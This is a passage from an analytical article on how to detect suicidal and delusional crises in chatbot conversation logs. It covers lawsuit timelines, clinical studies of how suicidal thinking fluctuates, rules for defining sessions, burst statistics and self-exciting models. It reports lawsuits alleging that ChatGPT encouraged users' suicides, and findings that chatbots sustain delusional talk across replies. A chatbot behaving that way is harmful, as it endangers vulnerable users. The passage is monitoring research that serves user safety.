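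Other filings give rougher dates. Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal, first used ChatGPT for technical problems. She began asking it about suicidal thoughts the following year, according to Cyprus Mail's *Mother sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). Social Media Victims Law Center's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI* describes exchanges that escalated in her last days, and according to the headline of CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, one took place the night she died. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork and questions about faith. According to Focal News, the lawsuit dates his first suicidal messages to late March 2026 and his last to 22 April.

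| User | Ordinary use from | First dated suicidal thoughts in the chats | Death or last dated message | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | September 2024 | December 2024 | 11 April 2025 | About 4 months |
| Shamblin | October 2023 | 2 June 2025 | 25 July 2025 | 53 days |
| Carrier | 2023 | 2024 | 2 July 2025 | At least 6 months |
| Habib | 2023 | Late March 2026 | 22 April 2026 | About 4 weeks |

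All four had roughly three months to more than two years of ordinary use beforehand, so a system could have calculated a baseline for each. The time left after the first disclosure ranged from about four weeks to more than six months.

Michael Lines, whose religious mania appeared among the faster delusion cases, survived his attempt. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that, minutes before losing consciousness, he told ChatGPT what he had done, and that paramedics found him hours later. An alarm on that message would have come after the attempt (a negative lead time), but it could still have brought help hours sooner, which in some cases could prevent a death.

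These cases are a biased sample. Raine's parents searched his devices after his death, and Shamblin's mother reset his password to get into his account. A family that finds no warnings in a log has less reason to sue, so the filings can't show how often a crisis builds up visibly over weeks, or how many users write similar messages and recover.

### Suicidal thoughts can change within hours

Clinical studies avoid some of this selection because they recruit people before anyone knows their outcomes. Their main tool is ecological momentary assessment, in which a phone prompts participants to rate their thoughts and feelings several times a day. Evan Kleiman and colleagues used it in *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors* (2017). They spent 28 days following 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year, and an average of about 10 days following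 36 psychiatric inpatients. Both groups answered the prompts about 2.5 times a day.

In both groups, more than a quarter of the ratings of suicidal thoughts differed from the one a few hours earlier by at least a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread). Nearly every participant had at least one change that large. Hopelessness and loneliness also changed within hours and tended to be high when suicidal thoughts were, but they were of limited use for predicting the next change in those thoughts.

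At that rate, a person would have roughly four or five large jumps a week. If half were upward, a detector that flagged every large rise would raise about two alarms a week per person, though most of these people were not about to make an attempt. Sharp rises are common in this group, so one alone is weak evidence of an emergency.

In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking* (2023), Daniel Coppersmith and colleagues followed 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for 42 days and collected 20,255 observations. They surveyed participants sometimes hours apart and sometimes every 10 minutes for an hour. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. A participant's current desire to die helped predict their desire up to about 20 hours later, while their current intent to act on it helped predict their intent only up to two to three hours later.

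The researchers estimated that a severe state of suicidal desire lasted 9.5 hours when they used prompts hours apart, but only 1.4 hours when they used prompts 10 minutes apart. If someone gives high ratings at noon and at six, with none in between, the data cannot show whether they had one long crisis or two short ones. Chat logs have the same problem, with less regular gaps, because they contain evidence only for the hours when the person chooses to write.

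*Don't Miss the Moment* (2022), a review by Liia Kivelä and colleagues, covers 45 articles from 23 studies of this type. It confirms that suicidal thoughts fluctuate substantially over hours and days, and finds larger fluctuations in people whose average level is higher. This is a problem if an episode is defined as a fixed margin above the baseline, because a margin wide enough for a user who seldom mentions suicide will be too narrow for one who often does. The margin should therefore depend on how much each person's signal normally varies.

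These studies measure thoughts, and most suicidal thoughts don't lead to an attempt. Research on the move from thought to attempt relies on interviews with survivors. In *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues asked 82 patients at a university hospital about their recent attempts, and 47.6% said that 10 minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that crisis and the attempt. In *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters* (2001), Thomas Simon and colleagues studied 153 people aged 13 to 34 who had survived nearly lethal attempts, and 24% reported less than five minutes between the decision and the attempt.

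The two percentages are not directly comparable because one interval starts at the first thought and the other at the decision. *Impulsive Suicide Attempts* (2015), a review of such research by Jurgita Rimkeviciene and colleagues, found no agreed definition of an impulsive attempt. Survivors may also misremember a period of extreme distress, and people who died cannot be interviewed. Still, the answers suggest that not every crisis gives hours of warning. Someone who acts within 10 minutes may never open a chatbot in that time.

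A decision that takes minutes can follow months of suicidal thoughts. Deisenhammer asked patients to time their latest crisis, not any earlier ones. Raine's log, as his family's lawyers describe it, contains months of growing disclosure and several attempts within days of each other.

### A ramp over weeks and an acute phase of hours

The evidence points to both a slow ramp, in which risk signals rise over weeks or months, and an acute phase, the hours in which a person forms or states an intention to self-harm and may act on it. Either can occur without the other, and a detector built for one will detect the other poorly.

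To detect a ramp, a system needs a long history of flags and a baseline from before the rise. If Raine's weekly flags rose in a straight line from 2.5 to 20, they would grow by about 0.9 a week and never exceed the average of the previous four weeks by more than about 2.3. They would, however, reach 17.5 above December's level of 2.5. The system should also track the number of flags, not only their share of messages, and update the count at least daily, because weekly checks would give only about four readings during a ramp as short as Habib's. If it adds up small excesses over time, as change-point tests do, it can detect a ramp even when no single week looks alarming.

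To detect an acute phase, the system has to judge each message as it arrives. A single check at a random time of day has about a one-in-five chance of falling within a conversation as long as Shamblin's last, and a 4% to 13% chance of falling within a state that lasts one to three hours. An hourly check would have run four or five times that night, but even an hour's delay uses up much of the time available. In this phase, the number of messages matters less than whether they contain a plan for that night, a farewell or a statement that the person has already acted.

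When a user's signals have risen for weeks, the acute detector can be made more sensitive, so that it reacts to an ambiguous message it would let pass from someone else. The system should discount a wish to die more slowly than a statement of intent. The results of Coppersmith and colleagues suggest that a wish to die is still informative a day later, while a statement of intent is most informative about the next two or three hours. Old statements of intent still belong in the longer record, because Raine's alleged attempts came days apart.

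The response has to be equally fast. A reviewer who reads alarms each morning could act on a ramp that began in January, but on 25 July would have opened Shamblin's conversation after he had died.

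## Grouping messages into sessions and episodes

To compare sessions, a program has to decide where each one starts and ends. A log timestamps each message but doesn't mark sessions, and the gaps between messages range from seconds to months. Web analysts have had the same problem since the 1990s and usually solve it with an inactivity cut-off. When a user pauses for longer than a set time, the next message starts a new session.

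### Choosing the inactivity cut-off

Conversations can't replace sessions. A single conversation may contain pauses of several days, as *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) found, and some products don't have separate conversations at all. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a chatbot that kept all of a user's messages in one continuous thread. A 30-minute cut-off divided these threads into 16,511 sessions, which lasted about seven minutes on average.

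An analyst can derive the cut-off from the data. *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues, 2014) plots the gaps between each user's successive actions together on a logarithmic scale. The plot usually has two humps, one at around a minute from people who are still active and one at around a day from people who left and returned. The cut-off goes at the low point between them.

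To place it exactly, the researchers fit a bell curve to each hump and find the gap g at which the two curves cross:

λ₁ N(log₂ g; μ₁, σ₁) = λ₂ N(log₂ g; μ₂, σ₂)

Here N is the normal density, λ is the share of all gaps that belong to a hump, μ is its centre and σ is its width. For 36 million searches on AOL, the centres were 104 seconds and about 32 hours, and the curves crossed at 115 minutes. The same curves show what other cut-offs would cost:

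| Cut-off | Pauses within a session that it would wrongly split | Breaks between sessions that it would wrongly join |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8% | 0.3% |
| 60 minutes | 4% | 1% |
| 115 minutes | 2% | 3% |

Halfaker and colleagues applied the method to twelve kinds of activity, including Wikipedia edits and film ratings. Ten of the crossing points fell between 29 and 115 minutes. The other two were 14 minutes between online games and 335 minutes between questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, where the plot had no clear valley. They recommend one hour as a general rule.

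The usual 30-minute cutoff has a weaker basis. Halfaker and colleagues trace it to a 1995 study of web browsing by Catledge and Pitkow, who added one and a half standard deviations to the mean gap of 9.3 minutes and got 25.5 minutes. Later researchers rounded this up to 30.

Meiss, Duncan and colleagues (2010), in *What's in a Session*, found no natural cut-off in two months of web browsing by 967 students in a university dormitory. As they lengthened the cut-off, the number and length of sessions changed smoothly without settling at any cut-off, and they called the choice "purely arbitrary". Each student's gaps roughly followed a power law, with the frequency of a gap of length g proportional to g^−1.6. On a logarithmic scale, the curve falls steadily and has no valley.

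Halfaker and colleagues reply that earlier researchers had not looked for two humps on a logarithmic scale. The data also differ, because the dormitory study covered all of the students' web activity, while most later data came from single services. A chatbot is a single service, so a valley between the humps seems likely for most users. Someone who talks to it from morning until night may be more like the students, so an analyst should check that person's plot before relying on the general rule.

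For chatbots, the choice of cut-off has little effect on averages, but it can still change what the data show about one person's worst night. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) applied a one-hour cut-off to American households' ChatGPT use and obtained 409,133 sessions from 263,008 conversations. A 30-minute cut-off gave 4.9% more sessions, and a two-hour cut-off gave 4.4% fewer. The study also started a new session whenever the user switched conversations, so it would count an evening spread over five conversations as at least five sessions. Li and colleagues found that their main results held with cut-offs of 60 and 90 minutes.

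The gaps that separate sessions should be measured from one user message to the next, because some chatbots write first. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) published the logs of ten people who used a companion chatbot for up to 120 days. The chatbot wrote first on 217 of the 430 days with activity. If its messages were included, a greeting that the user never answered could count as a session.

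### One night counted four ways

Suppose a user writes from 21:00 to 23:30, pauses for 45 minutes, and writes again from 00:15 to 04:30. A 30-minute cut-off splits this into two sessions of 2.5 and 4.25 hours, while a 60-minute cut-off treats it as one session of 7.5 hours.

Suppose also that a classifier flags 3 messages before the pause and 9 after it, and that the user moves among three conversations during the night. An alarm that needs 10 flags in one unit would sound only with the longer cut-off:

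| Unit | Flags in each unit | Alarm at 10 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 5, 4 and 3 | No |
| Calendar day | 3 on Friday, 9 on Saturday | No |
| Session, 30-minute cut-off | 3 and 9 | No |
| Session, 60-minute cut-off | 12 | Yes |

Starting each day at 04:00 instead of midnight would help, but it would still assign the last half hour to the next day.

A longer cut-off can also join unrelated requests. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for a product image, returns 40 minutes later with a personal problem, and returns again after 47 minutes with a factual question. A 60-minute cut-off would combine all three into one session.

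Some analysts therefore use topic as well as time. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), a study of more than 14 million search requests made by AI agents, added a request to an existing session only if it continued the topic and came within 10 minutes. That rule suits software that runs several searches at once. In a crisis log it could be harmful, because it would split the session just as a user turned from homework to despair. It is safer to define the session by time and record the change of topic as a feature.

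An online system also can't detect that a session has ended until the cut-off has passed. With a 60-minute cut-off, it would detect at 05:30 that this session had ended at 04:30. It should therefore update the count with every message instead of waiting for the session to close.

### Clustering sessions by their features

Once the log is divided into sessions, a program can describe each one with a few numbers, such as its length, its starting hour, the share of flagged messages and how similar its topics are to the user's usual ones. Clustering groups sessions with similar numbers. In k-means, a common method, the analyst chooses the number of groups, k. The program places k centres among the sessions, assigns each session to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

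The features need a common scale first, or whichever has the largest numbers will dominate. A usual choice is

z = (x − m) / s

where x is the session's value, m is the user's own average and s is the standard deviation. Lengths work better as logarithms, since a few very long sessions would otherwise stretch the scale. Hours need a circular scale that puts 23:30 close to 00:30.

Suppose the user's sessions typically last 15 minutes, with a standard deviation of one doubling, and 1% of the user's messages usually have flags, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The Friday session is 30 times the usual length, or 4.9 doublings, so its z-score for length is 4.9. If 12 of the user's 240 messages that night had flags, the share is 5% and its z-score is 2. A second session of the same length, in which the user wrote computer code and no messages had flags, would have z-scores of 4.9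 for length and −0.5 for flag share.

The coding session lies 2.5 units from the crisis and 4.9 from a typical session, so k-means would tend to group it with the crisis. If the analyst gives flags three times the weight, the distances become 7.5 and 5.1, and the coding session is now closer to the typical session. This weight can't be calculated from the data because it depends on whether the analyst is looking for unusual nights or dangerous ones.

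Product changes can also shift the features. When Li and colleagues randomly gave some users a warmer chatbot persona, those users had 24.2% more exchanges than users given a neutral persona on the same underlying model. An analyst who didn't know about such a change could mistake its effect for a change in the users.

Clustering is most useful for sorting many users' sessions offline. A person who has had only one crisis may have only one or two crisis sessions, too few to form a separate cluster.

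### Joining sessions into an episode

A crisis may last several nights, so the analyst also needs a rule for joining sessions. Studies of online shopping offer a model. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) combined a customer's consecutive logins into one "journey" unless at least 48 hours separated them. When the study also split journeys between orders placed more than 8 hours apart, the share of each journey type barely changed.

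The 48-hour rule should join only high-risk sessions, those with flags well above the user's baseline. If it joined every session, it would fail for people who use a chatbot daily. One of the ten participants in RealCompanion wrote on all 111 days of the log, so no pause could have reached 48 hours and the whole log would have become one episode.

The analyst then has three choices to make: the inactivity cut-off, the number of flags that makes a session high-risk, and the longest gap to bridge between such sessions. Suppose the user from the Friday example normally has less than one flag per session and then has this week:

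- Monday, 20:00 to 21:00: 4 flags
- Wednesday, 22:00 to 23:00: 5 flags
- Friday, 21:00, to Saturday, 04:30: 12 flags, with the 45-minute pause
- Sunday, 22:00 to 23:30: 7 flags

If an alarm sounds at 01:00 on Saturday, its detection delay depends on the rules:

| Inactivity cut-off | Flags for high risk | Longest gap joined | Onset | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6 | 48 hours | Saturday, 00:15 | 45 minutes |
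| 60 minutes | 6 | 48 hours | Friday, 21:00 | 4 hours |
| 60 minutes | 4 | 48 hours | Wednesday, 22:00 | 51 hours |
| 60 minutes | 4 | 72 hours | Monday, 20:00 | 101 hours |

The messages and the alarm are the same in every row, so a company could make its detector look faster by choosing a stricter definition of an episode. It should set its definitions before testing and publish the delay under several of them. Lead time is harder to manipulate because it doesn't depend on the onset.

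A few high-risk sessions can also fall close together by chance, so joining nearby sessions doesn't prove that they form a real group. Statistical tests can check whether the sessions cluster more than chance would predict. Tests for a change in the level of risk can date the start of an episode without requiring a fixed number of flagged sessions.

### Trajectories in simulated conversations

Clustering can also sort whole conversations by how they develop. Veith Weilnhammer and colleagues clustered simulated chats this way in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* and found four patterns. They combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance, to create 30 simulated users. A language model played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of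 at most 10 turns. A second model scored each of the chatbot's replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

The scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. The researchers then treated each conversation as a list of ten scores and used k-means to sort the lists into the four groups: low risk, gradual escalation, early escalation, and recovery.

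The four groups are not sharply separated. The researchers chose four because it gave the highest average silhouette width, which measures how much closer each conversation is to its own group than to the next nearest. Four groups scored 0.323 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.305 for three and 0.293 for five. Many conversations ended before turn 10, and the researchers filled the missing turns by repeating the last score, which could make a high final score look sustained. When they continued those conversations to the full ten turns, 83.5% of conversations stayed in the same group.

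A further experiment suggests that early detection could be useful. The researchers found the first reply that scored 7 or more in a conversation, replaced it with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies scored lower than those in an unchanged copy of the conversation, and the difference was still detectable five turns later.

The simulation does not show whether real conversations follow these patterns. The model that played the user had instructions to provoke unsafe replies and could stop once it succeeded, so the rise in scores partly reflects deliberate pressure. A "recovery" means only that the chatbot's replies improved, so the user might still be in danger. Weilnhammer and colleagues say that the method is for comparing models, not for predicting any individual's risk.

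A single exchange is also hard to label. In their check of the scoring, clinicians' ratings correlated with the model's at 0.49 and with one another's at only 0.41. An analyst who tests a detector against one clinician's labels should expect another clinician to disagree with many of them.

### Abrupt changes between sessions

In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), 24 university students had ten daily sessions of about five minutes with a voice chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. After each session, they rated five aspects of the relationship, including enjoyment and how comfortable they felt about disclosing personal matters. A change from one session to the next counted as a "crash" if it was more than one standard deviation below the average change, and as a "surge" if it was more than one standard deviation above it.

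Depending on the rating, crashes made up 9% to 17% of the 202 changes between sessions, and surges made up 14% to 23%. Figures of this size follow largely from the definition, so they aren't evidence that relationships with chatbots often break down. In a normal distribution, about 16% of values lie more than one standard deviation below the average, and about 16% lie more than one standard deviation above it.

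The researchers then tried to detect these events from the students' words, voices and faces. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of alarms are correct as the detector becomes more sensitive. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about the event's frequency. When the data included the session in which the event happened, scores ranged from 0.073 to 0.300. The lowest was for crashes in comfort with disclosure, which made up 8.9% of changes, so the detector did no better than chance. The highest was for surges in conversation quality, where chance would give about 0.228.

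Forecasts used only the sessions before the event and scored between 0.116 and 0.249. For crashes in disclosure, the forecast scored 0.196, well above the 0.073 for detection, even though the detector had one more session of data. Sumida and colleagues suggest that some crashes begin as a gradual drift visible in earlier sessions, but there were only 18 such crashes, so the difference could also be noise. The most reliable signs in the crash forecasts were departures from a student's usual behaviour, especially in the voice, which somewhat supports comparing users with their own baselines.

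None of these events was a mental health crisis. A student who enjoyed a session less than the last one had a crash by this definition, while a user developing a delusion might report a surge in closeness to the chatbot. The study therefore can't show how well a detector would find delusions or suicidal crises, which are rarer and may look quite different.

Longer records of real use also cover few people. Among the ten participants in RealCompanion, one exchanged 115 messages with the chatbot over 36 days and another exchanged 12,627 over 115 days. Two people account for 73% of all the messages, so a "typical" session calculated from the pooled data would mostly describe those two.

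## Bursts and what sustains them

Even flags that arrive at random sometimes fall close together, so a test for bursts needs a model of what chance alone would produce. The simplest model is the Poisson process, in which events happen independently of one another at a constant rate. If the rate is r events a day, the chance that a gap lasts longer than x days is e^(−rx), and a period of T days contains rT events on average. A burst is a run of events closer together than a constant rate would produce.

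### Clustering beyond chance

In the calm months of log C, the user averages 2.5 flags a week, or about 0.36 a day. If those flags followed a Poisson process, two or more would fall on the same day about 18 times a year, and three or more about twice a year, so neither would justify an alarm. Six flags in one day would happen by chance about once in 1,300 years, so the first bad day in log C is clearly a burst.

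A constant rate describes people poorly, though, because they sleep and keep to routines. Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009), in *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, studied 394 e-mail accounts at a European university over 83 days. In their model, people start e-mail sessions at times that follow a daily and weekly rhythm, then send several messages in quick succession. A test at the 5% level rejected this model for only one of the 394 users.

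Chatbot users probably behave much the same. Two flags an hour apart may show only that the user was awake and already typing. A test that assumes a constant rate of flags would therefore find bursts on many ordinary evenings.

### The burstiness coefficient

Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*, set out to measure burstiness with a single number, so that researchers could compare systems as different as e-mail and earthquakes. Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, give the usual form of their coefficient:

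B = (s − m) / (s + m)

Here m is the mean of the gaps between events and s is their standard deviation. If all the gaps are equal, s is 0 and B is −1. In a long Poisson process, s equals m, so B is 0. B approaches 1 when a few huge gaps separate many tiny ones.

Suppose a log contains 11 flags. The first comes 240 hours before the second, the next eight gaps last one hour each, and the last flag follows after another 240 hours. The ten gaps add up to 488 hours, so m is 48.8. Their standard deviation s is 95.6, and

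B = (95.6 − 48.8) / (95.6 + 48.8) ≈ 0.32

The positive value correctly indicates that the flags are clustered, but not where, because B doesn't depend on the order of the gaps. If both long gaps came first, the burst would be happening now instead of ten days ago, and B would still be 0.32. If four short gaps came before the first long gap and four after it, there would be two bursts of five flags and the same B. B doesn't depend on the unit of time either, so nine flags in eight days, with 240 days of silence on either side, would also give 0.32.

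Short logs cause a further problem. Kim and Jo show that with n gaps B cannot exceed

(√(n − 1) − 1) / (√(n − 1) + 1)

which is 0.5 for ten gaps. A user with ten gaps can therefore never look as bursty as one with thousands. Their corrected measure runs up to 1 whatever the length of the log, and it gives about 0.63 for this example.

A high B is also normal. In *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students, and found a B of 0.787 for their interactions with AI tools. They then gave a language model the same moments and let it decide when to interact, which produced a B of only 0.166. Simulated users may therefore be poor test data for a burst detector, because their timing is too even.

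*Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (2024) reviews several other summary measures. One is the memory coefficient, the correlation between each gap and the next, which does depend on the order of the gaps. Goh and Barabási found it small or negligible for human activity such as e-mail, phone calls and library loans, even though B-like measures were high. A short gap therefore does little to predict whether the next one will be short. The coefficient is also a single number for a whole log, so it can't provide the dates a monitoring system needs.

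### Kleinberg's two-state model

Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, developed a method that does give dates. Its original purpose was to organise Kleinberg's own e-mail archive. The simplest version assumes that the sender is always in one of two states, quiet or fast, and looks for the most plausible sequence of states:

1. Choose a quiet rate and a fast rate, in flags per day.
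2. Give every gap a cost in each state. For a gap of x days and a rate of r, the cost is rx − ln r, which is low when the gap suits the rate.
3. Choose a cost for each switch between states. If the chance of switching at any flag is p, the cost is ln((1 − p)/p), so rare switches are expensive.
4. Find the sequence of states with the lowest total cost. Every stretch in the fast state is a burst.

A program doesn't have to try every sequence. After each flag, it keeps only the best sequence that ends in the quiet state and the best one that ends in the fast state, then extends both to the next flag.

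For log C, the natural rates are 2.5 flags a week and 6 a day. We set the penalty for each switch to 5, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 150. The log gives only daily totals, so we assume the flags on the two bad days, Tuesday and Wednesday, come every two hours from 13:00 to 23:00.

| Gap | Length | Cost if quiet | Cost if fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gap in the calm months | 2.8 days | 2.03 | 15.01 |
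| Gap within a bad day | 2 hours | 1.06 | −1.29 |
| Night between the bad days | 14 hours | 1.24 | 1.71 |

The crisis contains ten two-hour gaps and one night. Staying in the quiet state throughout has a cost of 11.8. The fast state has a cost of −11.2, and switching into it and out again adds 10, for a total of −1.2. Only differences between costs matter, so a negative cost has no special meaning. The lowest-cost path therefore marks a burst from 13:00 on Tuesday to 23:00 on Wednesday.

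The switching penalty keeps one quiet night from splitting a burst. Taken alone, a 14-hour gap fits the quiet state slightly better, by about 0.5. But leaving the fast state for one night and returning would add a penalty of 10, so the burst continues through the gap. The switching penalty therefore replaces the separate allowance for short gaps that the daily-count rule needed.

If the method ran online, it would enter the fast state at the fourth flag. Each two-hour gap between flags adds 2.35 in favor of the fast state. The two gaps between three flags add 4.7, just short of the penalty for switching, while the three gaps between four flags add 7.1. The alarm would come at 19:00 on Tuesday, a detection delay of six hours. If the harm came at 23:00 on Wednesday, the lead time would be 28 hours, but the fixed weekly count raised its alarm four days after the harm.

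These results depend on the switching costs chosen. With a switching cost of 2, two flags two hours apart would trigger an online alarm, and two flags fall on the same day by chance 18 times a year. With a switching cost of 12, a retrospective run of the model would find no burst in log C.

The rates must be chosen just as carefully. With the rates for log C, any gap shorter than 12 hours fits the fast state better. The novelist in log D averages 15 flags a week, or one every 11.2 hours, and would stay in the fast state all year. Kleinberg avoids this by taking the base rate from the log itself, which in effect gives each user a baseline. Even then, a novelist who writes three evenings a week would probably produce a burst on each of them, and the model can't be used to distinguish productive evenings from desperate ones.

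A shuffling test can show whether flags cluster more than the user's messages do. Kleinberg kept the arrival times of 34,344 e-mails but randomly reassigned the messages to those times, then looked for bursts of particular words. A burst's weight measures how much better the burst state fits that stretch of messages than the quiet state does. The real archive had a total weight of 369,980, while 100 shuffled versions averaged 25,141, so the words clustered far more than the timing of the mail could explain. An analyst could test a chat log the same way by randomly reassigning the flags among the user's messages. If equally strong bursts still appear, the original bursts reflect only when the user was online.

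Kleinberg also extends the model to many states with increasingly high rates, which produces bursts within bursts. In the e-mail archive, three courses Kleinberg taught each appeared as a long burst containing two shorter ones around the exams. A self-harm crisis that builds over weeks and has a few acute hours might look similar. Each burst begins at one identifiable message, and in the archive that message often explained what followed, so a reviewer with little time could start there. However, the sharp boundary comes from the model, which would mark one even if the rise were gradual.

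### Self-exciting processes

A two-state model dates a burst without explaining it. One possible explanation is self-excitation, which means that each event makes further events more likely for a while. An earthquake sets off aftershocks, for example, and some of those set off more. Alan Hawkes described such processes mathematically in 1971. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, review the field that grew from this work. In the commonest form, the rate at time t is

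rate(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

where the sum covers every past event, at times tᵢ. The background rate μ produces events that have no predecessor. Each event then raises the rate by α, and this extra amount fades at a speed set by β, falling by half every ln 2 / β units of time.

The branching ratio is n = α/β, the average number of further events that one event triggers directly. Those events trigger n² more between them, and so on. If n is below 1, the chain eventually dies out, and the average size of the whole run, with the first event included, is 1/(1 − n). The run also fades more slowly than the influence of a single event, by the same factor. If the influence of one flag halves every three hours, the figures are:

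| Branching ratio | Average flags in the run | Time for the run to fade by half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No run |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 hours |
| 0.8 | 5 | 15 hours |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2.5 days |
| 0.99 | 100 | 12.5 days |

When the ratio is near 1, one event can lead to a long run because each flag triggers almost one more on average. At a ratio of 0.95, the tenth generation is still 60% as large as the first event, while at 0.5 it is only 0.1% as large. Raising the ratio from 0.8 to 0.95 quadruples the length of the run, even though no single message becomes much more influential.

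Epileptic seizures are a close parallel to crises in a log, because they also come in clusters and vary greatly between people. *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (Kanaster, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted such a model to the seizure diaries of 407 patients. Clusters averaged 2.2 seizures, which corresponds to a branching ratio of about 0.55, and a secondary seizure followed after 1.57 days on average. When the researchers left out the differences between patients, the model underestimated the background rate and overestimated self-excitation. The same error would arise in the invented logs if an analyst pooled the novelist with calmer users and assumed one background rate for all, because the novelist's frequent flags would then seem to trigger one another.

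The ratio can also change over time within one person's log. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, argues that many systems pass through short phases in which the ratio exceeds 1 and activity grows until something brings it down. Analysts usually fit a single constant ratio, which hides these phases. Sornette simulated a process whose ratio rose temporarily from 0.65 to 1.35. Fitting a constant ratio typically gave 0.96, and in 86% of cases the fit couldn't rule out a constant ratio of 1. Similarly, a chat log with one week of escalation could look like the log of a person who is always close to a crisis.

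An outside event can produce a burst that looks much like self-excitation. Someone who loses a job may write ten despairing messages in two days without any message prompting the next. Changing the chatbot's replies could end a run in which each exchange feeds the next, but it can't remove an outside cause. Sornette distinguishes the two by their fine timing, since triggered events, unlike outside ones, follow their predecessors at characteristic delays. When the method compared both explanations, it misclassified a purely outside surge as a runaway phase in fewer than 1% of simulations.

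But the method needs a lot of data. A phase at 1.35 with about 46 events was detectable only 45% of the time, even when Sornette gave the method the correct start and end, and Log C's crisis has only 12 flags. Self-exciting models therefore suit common signals, such as delusional messages, better than rare ones, such as statements of suicidal intent. The method also dates the end of a phase better than the start, because the first stages produce few events. When it had to find the dates, it placed the end within one time unit in 87% of simulations, but the start, which is more useful for early warning, in only 54%.

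### Four pathways of influence in 19 users' logs

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a related model to the logs of the 19 users who reported harm from chatbots. They investigated whether users and chatbots prompt each other to write delusional messages, or whether users would have followed the same course regardless. A language model had labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion.

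The model has four pathways of influence: from the user to the chatbot, from the chatbot to the user, from the user to the user's own later messages, and from the chatbot to its own later messages. Each pathway keeps a running total z, which rises with every delusional message from its source and then fades:

z(now) = e^(−λ) × (z(before) + new delusional messages)

The decay rate λ differs between pathways. The totals then determine the chance that the next message endorses a delusion. For a user's message, the equation is

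log-odds = a + b₁ × z(chatbot to user) + b₂ × z(user to user)

and the chatbot's messages have an equation of the same form. (The log-odds of a probability P is ln(P/(1 − P)), so adding 0.7 roughly doubles the odds.) As in a Hawkes process, each event gives a push that decays exponentially. Unlike a Hawkes process, the model takes the messages as given and predicts only which of them will be delusional.

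To test for mutual influence, Mehta and colleagues removed the pathway from chatbot to user and fitted the model again. They compared the two versions with a likelihood-ratio test, whose statistic is twice the difference between the log probabilities of the data under the two versions. The statistic was 2988.49, with 3 degrees of freedom, one for each parameter removed. The threshold for significance at the 0.1% level is about 16.

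The statistic is large largely because the sample is. Across roughly 181,000 user messages, the full model gave the observed label a probability about 0.8% higher on average. The pathway almost certainly exists as a statistical pattern, but knowing what the chatbot has said improves the forecast of a typical user message only slightly.

| Pathway | Coefficient | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence, in log-odds |
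|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A turn here is one message from the party being influenced. The model applies one turn of decay before a message has any effect, so the coefficients overstate the user's influence on the chatbot. After that decay, one delusional message from the user multiplies the odds that the chatbot's next reply is delusional by about 3.5, which for a typical participant would raise the probability from 7% to 21%. One turn later the odds are only 1.3 times their starting level, and after that the effect is close to zero. A delusional reply from the chatbot multiplies the odds that the user's next message is delusional by 1.7, which would raise the probability from about 5% to 8%. This effect fades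 more slowly than the user's effect on the chatbot.

The chatbot's influence on its own later replies lasts longest. One delusional reply multiplies the odds that the next is delusional by 2.6, and the odds are still nearly 40% higher five replies later. This effect builds with repetition, so if a chatbot has endorsed a delusion in every reply for a long stretch, the model's estimate of the chance that it will do so again is about 81%, even if the user has stopped saying anything delusional. In the logs, the chatbot's previous replies raised the odds of a delusional reply more than sevenfold during a quarter of its messages. The user's influence on their own messages was that strong only 2.8% of the time.

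Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to set off sharp rises in delusional talk, while chatbots keep it going, and they compare the chatbot to a flywheel. They also measured how long high influence tended to last. This persistence was detectable for 17 chatbot messages in the chatbot's influence on itself, compared with four in the user's influence on the chatbot.

As in the case of Allan Brooks, the chatbot's replies are worth classifying as well as the user's messages. About twice as many replies as user messages were delusional, and the labels on the replies were somewhat more accurate. The finding also suggests testing whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as Mehta and colleagues recommend, and not only whether it avoids one.

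### From prediction to cause

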